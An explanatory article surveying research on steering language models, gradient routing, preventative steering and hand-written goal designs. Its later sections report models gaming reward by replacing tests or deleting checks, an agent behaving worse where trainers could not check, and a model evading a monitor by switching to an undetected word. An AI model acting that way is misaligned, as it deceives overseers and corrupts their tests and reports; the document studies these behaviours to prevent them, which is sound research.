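In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a steering vector with a preference objective called RePS, rather than computing it as an average. Each training example has a prompt x, an ordinary answer y, and an answer yᶜ that includes a concept, such as "terms related to apple trees". The objective trains the vector w to make yᶜ more likely when engineers add it, and y more likely when they remove it.

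Let L(y) be the average log-probability per token of an answer. Then

Δ⁺ = β⁺L(yᶜ) − L(y), with w added

Δ⁻ = β⁻L(y) − L(yᶜ), with w removed

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

The factor β⁺ is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model considers yᶜ much less likely than y, so training tries harder on concepts that the model would rarely mention. The factor β⁻ does the same for y. To remove w, they subtract the part of the activations that points along it:

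h' = h − [max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²] w

With w = (1, 0), this turns (4, 3) into (0, 3) and leaves (−4, 3) unchanged.

An earlier objective, BiPO, compares the steered model with the unedited one, which discourages large changes. Wu and colleagues dropped this comparison because the unedited model is very unlikely to produce some targets, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

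They tested RePS on AxBench, a benchmark from 2025 with 500 concepts that researchers found in Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. A judge model gives each answer 0 to 2 points for containing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. A model that writes about apple trees and ignores the question gets nothing. The table gives scores for one layer of each model.

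| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 3, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.547 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.269 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.217 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | not tested |

Difference of means uses the same basic idea as CAA, and it did badly on AxBench. RePS did much better but still did worse than a written prompt on the larger models. Nobody had compared the answers in these pairs either. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers with the concept, and they were called "preferred" only because they contained it. AxBench therefore measures how well an edit carries a chosen concept, which is only part of carrying a human preference.

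Users can argue with a prompt, though. Wu and colleagues compared a system prompt with a RePS vector on 20 writing rules while users told the model to ignore the prompt. On the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, the prompt scored 0.427 and the vector 0.870. On the 27-billion-weight model, they scored 0.275 and 0.734. The prompt did worse on larger models, apparently because those are also better at following the user's instruction to ignore it. In a separate test without such instructions, prompts suppressed concepts better than the vectors did. An owner who wants a robot to protect the flower beds whatever visitors tell it might accept a somewhat clumsier robot.

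### Why steering has side effects

Adding a steering vector to a model's activations changes every signal that lies partly along that vector. Suppose the activations are h = (1, 3). The first number is how polite the answer will be, which is the target, and the second is how closely it will stick to the question. The steering vector is v = (2, −1), perhaps because the politest answers in the example pairs also strayed from the question. Adding v gives (3, 2), so the answer becomes more polite but sticks less closely to the question.

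| Strength α | Target reading | Unrelated reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |

Doubling the strength α from 1 to 2 raises the target reading from 3 to 5 and lowers the unrelated reading from 2 to 1. If engineers can accept a loss of at most 0.5 on the unrelated reading, α can't exceed 0.5, and the target reading reaches only 2.

In this example, they could replace v with (2, 0) and avoid the problem, but in a real model they would first have to know every signal that matters and where it lies. They could also collect pairs in which polite answers don't ramble, but two answers nearly always differ in several ways.

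### How far can people steer?

Raj used this kind of limit to test CAA on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, survival instinct and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). Raj tried to increase and decrease each behaviour in each model, which made 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose a layer by its effect on the behaviour, then the strength with the largest effect that stayed within the limit. The limit was a loss of at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests of knowledge and common sense. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed as intended and the losses stayed within the limit.

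| Budget | Combinations with any steering | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages leave out combinations for which the best choice was not to steer at all. Of all 56 combinations, only 16% survived with a 1-point budget and 71% with a 3-point budget. At 1 point, the failures were nearly always due to side effects, since 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions. At 3 points, 11 of the 55 settings failed on side effects and 7 failed to change the behaviour, including 3 that failed on both. Some of the failures may be due to noise, because Raj requires statistical confidence that the loss is within the budget, and a 1-point loss is hard to measure with fewer than 2,000 questions.

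CAA raised the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points on average across all the settings. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the vector's direction mattered.

The budget didn't prevent larger losses in skills outside the three tests. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on maths word problems fell by 10.2 points on average, three times the loss the budget allowed on those tests. That figure is uncertain because each setting was tested on only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically significant in just 14 of 56 cases.

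Raj's main tests had two possible answers per question. The study also had the models write freely, and a judge model scored each behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended. But steering towards refusal made the models refuse slightly less, and steering in either direction made them hallucinate more. A vector that helps a model pick the true answer from two options may therefore not help it write truthfully. This test used only 24 prompts for each behaviour, but someone who wants an honest model would care more about it than about the multiple-choice test.

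### Steering compared with prompting

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their test suite, SteerScope, measures how strongly each method introduces a concept, much as AxBench does, and how much it harms other things, such as fluency, maths, refusals and truthfulness. They weight eleven kinds of harm equally in an average and compare methods at every strength, because a method can look harmless at a low strength and effective at a high one.

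In both models, any activation method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also did more harm on average. The table gives results for the smaller model at each method's best overall strength. The largest possible gain or loss was 2 points.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
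| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR, a learned direction at every layer with a gate that sets its strength for each token, is the best argument for steering in this study. Its effect reached 1.31, while the prompt, which has no strength setting, reached only 0.96. A-PSR may suit someone who needs the stronger effect and can tolerate answers that drift off topic. Some activation methods also did better than the prompt on particular skills. Weighting all eleven harms equally is a judgment call, and a developer who cares mainly about one of them could reasonably rank the methods differently.

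The edits also did more harm when prompts were not in English. Yang and colleagues kept the strengths they had chosen in English and tested the methods in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most edits still brought in the concept, but the models' answers became less relevant. The loss in relevance rose from 0.48 to 0.82 for RePS and from 0.11 to 0.20 for prompting. An engineer who tested only in English would correctly expect most edits to bring in the concept in the other languages, but would miss much of the damage.

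Weak steering sometimes improved skills unrelated to the target, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests that the concepts share directions, as the two readings do in the example above.

### Editing fewer numbers, and only when needed

If side effects come from moving too many signals at once, it might help to change fewer activations. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, start from the fact that a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, which they write as

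Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where W₁, W₂ and so on are the columns of the table. Each entry of x therefore controls how much of one column the layer adds, and different columns make different words likelier.

Without steering, a Llama 2 model answered 70.5% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Steering all 128 entries of one attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, raised this to 73.7%, while steering a single entry raised it to 74.5%. That entry was the best of about 32 tested, so some of its lead may be luck. Steering other entries made the model worse.

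The AUSteer method picks entries by counting how often each one is higher for the good answer than for the bad answer in a pair. If an entry is higher in 90 of 100 pairs and the general strength is 0.5, the method multiplies it by 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, so an activation of 2 becomes 2.9. If an entry is usually lower for the good answer, the method shrinks it. AUSteer uses only the direction of each difference, not its size.

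By editing at most 100 activations, AUSteer raised a Gemma 2 model's average on five reasoning and maths tests from 78.2% to 84.0%. The best method that edits whole blocks reached 82.1%, and editing at most 100 randomly chosen activations gave 79.1%. On prompts about what people prefer, with GPT-5-mini as judge, AUSteer's answers beat the originals by 30 points, compared with 25.5 for the same block method. Three human raters saw less of a difference, giving AUSteer 4.7 out of 5 for meeting the goal, the same as one rival and 0.2 more than another.

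SteerScope also tested AUSteer and found an overall gain below 0.1 on the smaller model, perhaps because AUSteer multiplies activations the model already has. Multiplying can strengthen a tendency to answer correctly, but it can't bring apple trees into an answer if the activations for apple trees are zero. Choosing finer units seems to help with some preferences but may not help with others.

Engineers can also vary the strength of an edit, since a fixed edit changes the activations by the same amount even when the model is already doing what they want. In the earlier example, suppose one input gives h = (1, 3) and another gives h = (5, 3), and the target reading should be 5. With α fixed at 2, the first becomes (5, 1), as intended, but the second becomes (9, 1), unnecessarily losing 2 points on the unrelated reading. If α = (5 − target reading)/2 instead, the first input gets α = 2 and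 the second gets α = 0.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn a rule of this form for every layer:

α = c·h + c₀

They learn c and c₀ from about ten example answers. Their method scored 88.0% over 11 tasks on Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 74.4% for a fixed strength. The difference was largest on harder tasks, such as step-by-step maths and translation. A fixed strength was about as good for shifting mood or style. A variable strength could also make one part of an answer more cheerful and another gloomier, which a fixed strength can't do.

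But success is weaker evidence about the direction when the strength is flexible. When Hsu and colleagues replaced their direction with a random one, the 70B model still scored 65.6%, compared with 35.6% for a random direction at a fixed strength. The learned rule uses the activations to determine when to push, so it can do much of the task by itself. Their original directions detected the concept with 97% average accuracy, compared with 68% for random ones. A random direction with a flexible strength might therefore steer well enough to be mistaken for a preference.

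### What do the comparisons express?

Even a perfect edit can only carry what's in the data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven collections of comparisons without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method, WIMHF, works in three steps:

1. Turn both answers into lists of numbers with a text-embedding model, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences.
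2. Have a language model describe each of the resulting 32 features, such as "uses emojis", and keep the descriptions that predict when the feature is active.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the length of the answers held fixed.

About four features were active for a typical pair. Together, they gave 67% of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model gave.

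Visitors to LMArena compare answers from two chatbots. Their strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the examples that Movva and colleagues examined, the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the other answer was often unsafe. Headings, lists and bold type raised the chance of winning by 19 points. Averaging activation differences over these votes would probably produce a vector that makes a model refuse less often and use more bullet points. Few developers would want that vector, even though it would carry the voters' preferences accurately.

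Movva and colleagues corrected this by swapping the labels on up to 1,000 of the comparisons where the feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the changed data picked the safe answer in 46.2% of test cases, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original votes and 25% for random guessing. Its other scores stayed about the same. The correction makes sense, but it replaces the voters' choices with the developers' view of what they should have chosen.

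Pref-CTRL learned from Reddit comparisons and from Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers. WIMHF covers both datasets. Reddit users favoured anecdotes and encouragement over practical advice (+10 points) and answers without qualifications (+8). In Anthropic's dataset, people marked down answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question (−14). So if V learns these comparisons well, it may push a model towards sounding more certain than it should.

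Preference data can show which answer people chose without showing why. In a collection called Community Alignment, answers that mentioned sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen. The annotators may have disliked irrelevant advice rather than sustainability itself, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the centre or on the left, and in the examples the subject usually had nothing to do with the question. Movva and colleagues warn that their features only correlate with people's choices. An edit made from the same pairs could lead a model to avoid mentioning sustainability even when answering a question about recycling.

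People also disagree, and a single vector can't represent that. In Community Alignment, an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. If every annotator contributes one comparison, with +1 for lists and −1 for paragraphs, the average is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Adding the resulting vector pushes everyone's answers towards lists, including for those who prefer paragraphs. Adjustable strength would help, since each user could have their own α, even a negative one. Movva and colleagues found that learning a separate weight for each annotator on this feature slightly improved predictions of their choices.

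Some preferences never appear in a dataset. If the two answers in every pair treat a subject alike, we can't learn from people's choices what they think about it. The same problem arises when the delivery robot's owner compares only routes that do equal damage. No method of averaging, scoring or training a vector could recover w from those choices.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

Most of these tests used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and many of the models date from 2023 or 2024. Hsu and colleagues' results with the 70B Llama show that steering can still work on larger models, but prompting may gain more from size. Wu and colleagues found that a RePS vector beat the prompt at one of the two layers they tried on the smallest Gemma model, but was clearly behind on the 27B model. Larger models follow written preferences better, which should favour prompts on the strongest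 models too, at least when users aren't trying to override the prompt.

Methods that work on small models may also fail on larger ones. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Alex Turner and others that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models. They designed RePS partly to fix this, but tested it only on models with up to 27 billion weights.

Anthropic experimented on a far more capable system, Claude Fable 5, and found that pushing activations away from the representation of the grader changed what the model did. This tested whether the model used that representation, not how faithfully an edit carries a preference or what else the edit breaks. Answering those questions for a frontier model would require comparing the edit with a good prompt, fixing the settings in advance, and then testing many skills that the settings weren't chosen to protect. For closed models, only the companies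 that own them can do this, because outsiders don't have access to the activations.

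## Can training be arranged so that the preference sits in a known place?

Researchers who steer or edit a finished model have to work with whatever arrangement training produced. Developers who control the training can instead choose a place for the preference first, then arrange the training so that the preference ends up there.

### Which examples may change which weights

In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing changes that rule:

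1. Reserve part of the network for a topic or behaviour, and label the training examples that involve it.
2. Run the network on an example as usual, with every part switched on.
3. Work out how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. These numbers are the gradient.
4. Multiply each of them by a mask, which is 1 for the weights that this example may change and 0 for the others.

After training, people can delete the reserved part or change its strength.

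Suppose the delivery robot scores routes by

score = −minutes − (p + q) × damage,

where p is in the reserved part and q is in the rest of the network. Both start at 0. According to the log, the garden route (5 minutes, 1 unit of damage) should score −9, but the network gives it −5. Raising p or q would help equally, so ordinary training raises both until each is 2. An owner who then sets p to 6 gets a robot with w = 8, and one who deletes p still has a robot with w = 2. If the garden trips carry a label and the mask blocks changes to q, then p rises to 4 and q stays at 0. The owner can now set w just by setting p.

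The labels don't have to be complete. Suppose someone forgot to label one garden trip. If it comes late in training, p is already 4 and the score is right, so no error is left to change q. If it comes first and raises both numbers to 1, the labelled trips then bring p to 3 and leave q at 1. Once the reserved part has learned something useful from labelled examples, it also reduces the errors on similar unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) call this effect absorption in *Gradient Routing*.

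### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues used training to give one entry of a language model's residual stream a specific meaning, which a transformer's design doesn't do by itself. The model had 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient through only that entry of the stream in layers 6 to 18. The entry came to stand for California. It also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they hadn't restricted the gradient for those words. Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California.

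Deleting a part was less precise. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 words about virology to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on the biology texts the model was meant to forget, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. They then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and tried to reteach it the biology with two examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology texts and 0.03 higher on the web pages.

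Their third experiment comes closest to a preference. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost. The trainers wanted diamonds, but they could check which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares they were able to check. When it trained on rewards alone, it learned to avoid ghosts where the trainers could check and to walk to nearby ghosts where they couldn't. Cloud and colleagues gave the network two modules and routed the checked diamond trips to one and the checked ghost trips to the other. Then they ran the agent with only the diamond module. With 5% of squares open to checking, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many. (Ordinary training does about as well on this grid if it stops early, so the result is better evidence that routing can work than that anyone needs it.)

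### What routing costs

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a discouraging early follow-up, in which texts that appeared repeatedly in training could change only certain neurons. The model did worse than an ordinary one even before anyone deleted those neurons, and deleting them did more harm the longer the model had been trained.

Some of the drawback may come from where the mask acts. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at the activations, which also alters the updates to weights further back. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) applies the mask only to the weight updates themselves. To measure how much Spanish a model learns outside the part reserved for it, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The rest of the network learned as much Spanish from these as an ordinary model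 would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that number. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, this removed more biology than leaving the biology articles out of training, because articles on other subjects contain some biology too. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 after a standard method of making a finished model forget. The model also lost some general ability, equivalent to training with about 5% less computing power.

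In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model a large core that is always on and four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching the modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. Each module that is on adds about 10% to the active weights in the MLP layers. They measured a model's knowledge of a subject as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With half the training data unlabelled, switching off a module reduced this share to 60%, while training without the labelled texts reduced it only to 85%, because the model still learned from the unlabelled ones. With full labels, the modules came close to separately trained models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

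### Routing a tendency to cheat

Removing a model's knowledge of virology doesn't change its aims, but *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to something more like a goal, the tendency to cheat for reward. The method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to a language model, "retain" and "forget". During reinforcement learning, an imperfect monitor checks for cheating. When it flags an answer, the reward stays the same, but training on that answer updates only the forget neurons. The developers also train the model part of the time on a separate programming task with only the retain neurons on, so that it learns to work without the forget neurons. After training, they delete the forget neurons.

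In the main experiment, the model Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target number, using each number once. It submitted code for both its solution and the test of that solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by deleting the check that it had used each number once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first method.

When the researchers subtracted reward for flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought this model was honest. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers while both sets of neurons were on. Deleting the forget neurons reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. In a version of the task where it couldn't cheat, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more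 problems than before the training. A model with the same extra neurons but no routing still cheated in about 22% of its answers after the deletion.

The monitor couldn't detect the second and third tricks, yet the model didn't learn them. Ward and colleagues think this is because the first trick already earned the full reward, so there was little to gain from trying others. This can't explain their second experiment, in which Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of examples. Half of these showed cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating examples were labeled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it cheated in none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated in about 30%. Without that prompt, nearly all the methods produced little cheating, so the comparison is less informative about ordinary use. Each method also had only one training run.

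With GRAFT, useful skills may end up in the forget neurons and be lost when those neurons are removed. If the full model starts cheating every time, it produces no honest answers to learn from. In two of six small test environments, performance on the real task fell to near zero when the retain neurons weren't trained on their own. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, and didn't measure how common such settings are.

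The preference for flower beds needs a definite strength, unlike a tendency to cheat, which only has to be deleted. None of these experiments used a routed part to set a rate of exchange like w. Routing also doesn't determine what the reserved part learns from its examples. If every labelled garden is bumpy, the reserved part may learn to avoid bumps, and the engineers would then know where the preference was but be wrong about what it referred to.

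### Adding or removing a concept during fine-tuning

Other methods start with a trained model and control what further training strengthens. Most tests of these methods concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when someone asks an everyday question about their life.

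In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which pushes a model towards a bad trait while it trains. For a trait such as evil, developers ask the model the same questions with a prompt to be evil and with a prompt to be helpful. The difference between the model's average activations in the two cases is the persona vector. Developers add this vector to the activations at some layer during fine-tuning, as in ordinary steering, and stop when training ends.

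A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose the fine-tuning examples are easiest to match if the model's reading for "evil" is 3, and the reading starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce a reading of 3, which remains afterwards. If the added vector supplies the 3, the weights don't have to change, and the reading returns to 0 when the developers remove the vector. If the vector supplies 5, the weights learn to contribute −2, and the reading is −2 once the vector is removed.

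In an independent comparison, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that preventative steering was very good at preventing emergent misalignment when models learned from examples, and their answers stayed coherent. But it also made models worse at learning the narrow habit, and in reinforcement learning it could stop a model from learning its task at all. This may be because a model in reinforcement learning has to learn from its own attempts, and one steered towards evil makes few good ones. The best method overall mixed in ordinary good examples that misaligned models were much worse at predicting than an aligned model was, and it didn't alter the activations. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic task, preventative steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than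 with GRAFT.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept during training instead of adding a wanted one. It subtracts the part of the activations along the concept's direction, so fine-tuning has to fit the examples without using that direction. They reported about a tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment, with no loss of performance on the fine-tuning task. The method still depends on developers finding the right direction beforehand.

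Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the activations alone and add a penalty to the loss. They start with a normal model and a misaligned copy, and use a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between them. They keep a feature only if strengthening it makes the normal model misbehave and weakening it improves the misaligned one (or the reverse, for features that misalignment suppresses). During fine-tuning, the penalty for a feature that goes with misbehaviour is

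max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is its current activation and z₀ is its activation in the original model. If z₀ is 2, a rise to 5 costs 9 and a fall to 1 costs nothing.

A strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six narrow tasks, such as giving bad financial advice. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by about 4%. But the misbehaviour came back when fine-tuning ran much longer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's evidence suggests that the model had begun to produce it through other features or layers.

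### Goodfire's programme

Goodfire wants to develop such methods into a general way of training models, which it calls intentional design. It set out the idea in February 2026 and lists gradient routing, preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning among its inspirations. Its example is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts teaches both the maths and the pirate talk. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to estimate how one such text would change each of the model's features. The list included pirate talk, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A developer who could choose from this list might keep the maths and reject everything else.

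Goodfire has demonstrated the list. It reports that algorithms for making the choice exist but doesn't specify one, and it says its techniques can so far shape relatively simple behaviours and small circuits. It hopes that a language model with a written constitution could inspect what each example was about to teach and decide what to keep, and that developers could eventually specify complex behaviour directly. That would require tools that keep working as the meanings of the network's parts drift during training, which Goodfire lists as an unsolved problem. The same problem arises when a preference stays attached to a pattern after the concept has moved.

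### Does training against an internal measure hide the problem?

The main objection to this approach is that training pressure on an internal measure may lead a network to represent the same thing elsewhere. Suppose engineers want the robot to ignore damage, so they add a penalty on p while they keep training it on the old log. Fitting the log still requires p + q = 4. The solution with the lowest penalty is p = 0 and q = 4, which scores every route exactly as before. Engineers who check only p would wrongly conclude that they had succeeded.

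Goodfire accepts that simple methods fail in this way. If developers remove a feature's direction from the gradient while the training data still favours the concept, the model eventually finds another way to express it. If they train a model to lower a probe's reading, it can learn to evade the probe. The return of misbehaviour in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's long runs looks like the same effect. Monitors outside the network have a similar problem. In one of Ward and colleagues' small environments, a model earned extra reward for padding its answers with "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", and the monitor detected all of these except "indeed". With a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed" all the time.

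Developers don't have to set the measure against the data. When they route the garden trips to p, p supplies the whole 4 and q has nothing left to learn from the log. Preventative steering likewise adds a vector that supplies what the examples call for. In both cases, the loss contains no measure that the network could lower by hiding something, so the incentive to hide is removed. However, the reserved part or the added vector may not cover everything the data teaches.

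Goodfire also describes using a hallucination-detecting probe as a source of reward. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model as the copy processes the trained model's answers, so training can change those activations only by changing the answers. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations, kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and left the probe able to detect hallucinations in the trained model as well. It said that detailed results were forthcoming. The method leaves fewer ways to fool the probe, but a model could still learn to write false statements that the probe doesn't detect from the frozen copy's activations.

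Developers who use their best internal tools for training also need an independent way to check the result. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training and different, more thorough ones afterwards. This is sensible, but the two sets may share assumptions about how networks represent things, so both could miss the same things. The checks also need to follow long training runs, since the misbehaviour in *BLOCK-EM* returned only after prolonged fine-tuning.

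### Writing the deciding part by hand

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the decision out of the learned network. Meta's robot planner already does this. It combines a learned predictor with a search written by programmers, and its goal is given as a picture. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal by participants in a research programme under John Wentworth, would replace the picture with a person's values. A network learns only to predict observations. Other programs identify one person, the operator, in the network's model of the world and infer what that person wants. A hand-written search then looks for the actions whose predicted results best satisfy those wants.

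To infer the wants, the proposal prefers goals that are simple to state and that the person pursues well. In its simplest form, each candidate goal gets the weight

2^(−length) / P,

where the length is the number of bits it takes to write down the goal, and P is the probability that a random way of behaving would serve it at least as well as the person's behaviour does. Suppose the robot's owner always walks around the flower beds. For the goal "keep the flowers intact", P might be 0.01, and for "get some exercise" it might be 0.5. This favours the flowers by 50 to 1. If that goal takes three more bits to write down, simplicity favours exercise by 8 to 1, and the flowers still win by about 6 to 1.

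The paper lists many difficulties. Chess programs and thermometers also pursue simple goals well, so the system needs a reliable way to pick out the operator. People may be too inconsistent for any simple goal to fit them. It's also unclear, even in principle, how to find all the programs that a neural network is modelling. The hard search through a network is therefore still needed, but it now looks for the AI's model of a human instead of the AI's own goal. One commenter asked why anyone who could solve that would need the mathematics, since they could just see which bundle of preferences becomes active when the AI watches the operator. The paper tests the inference only on a very small example.

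SatisfIA, a project that described its work in 2024, also wants the part that decides to be hand-written, but it drops the idea of looking for the best result. Its agents have aspirations, such as making the expected total of something equal a chosen value. Suppose an agent at a market can buy one or two packs of three apples and should come home with four on average. It buys two packs with probability

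(4 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 1/3

and one pack otherwise. For longer tasks, the agent works out the lowest and highest totals it can expect from each situation, and passes a suitable target on to the next step. SatisfIA proves that the agent meets its aspiration exactly, on average, if the target is feasible and the world model predicts correctly.

Such an agent has less reason to look for the strange plans on which its concept of the goal is wrong, because an ordinary plan usually meets the target. But extreme outcomes can also average out to the target. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's earlier average temperature and chooses at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project therefore adds rules that favour moderate behaviour, but these are hard to get right. In one task, an agent had a week to collect fourteen apples and could pick or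 eat up to six a day. Two similar rules against extremes failed because they didn't account for enough of the future. One made the agent pick six apples on each of the first two days, and the other made it do nothing for four days and then pick six on each of the last two.

In both designs, engineers know where the goal goes because they built the slot for it, but they still have to fill it with something from a learned world model, so the pointers problem remains. The proof about apples holds for whatever the model classifies as apples. A robot with a hand-written w and a learned estimate of damage will protect the flower beds only if the estimate tracks the flowers' health.

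### What do hand-written designs give up?

Nobody has compared these two designs with ordinary training on a demanding task. The 2022 proposal anticipates the objection that it is uncompetitive, since training all the parts together lets them adapt to one another. It answers that separate parts might need less data. Thomas, who co-wrote it, later came to doubt that systems of this kind would lead to AGI, and now expects the core of intelligence to be a learned search inside a network trained as a whole. SatisfIA deliberately gives up the highest possible score, and its work by 2024 was mostly theory and simulations in simple environments.

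A hand-written search is also slow unless it has good shortcuts, and the 2022 proposal would learn these by training a network to predict the search's results. That would put some of the goal back into learned weights, and Jeremy, another co-author, came to see unintended goals in the learned parts as the proposal's main problem. Even harmless shortcuts could cause trouble if someone later changed the goal. For example, a robot newly told to avoid a garden might still consider only routes that cross it.
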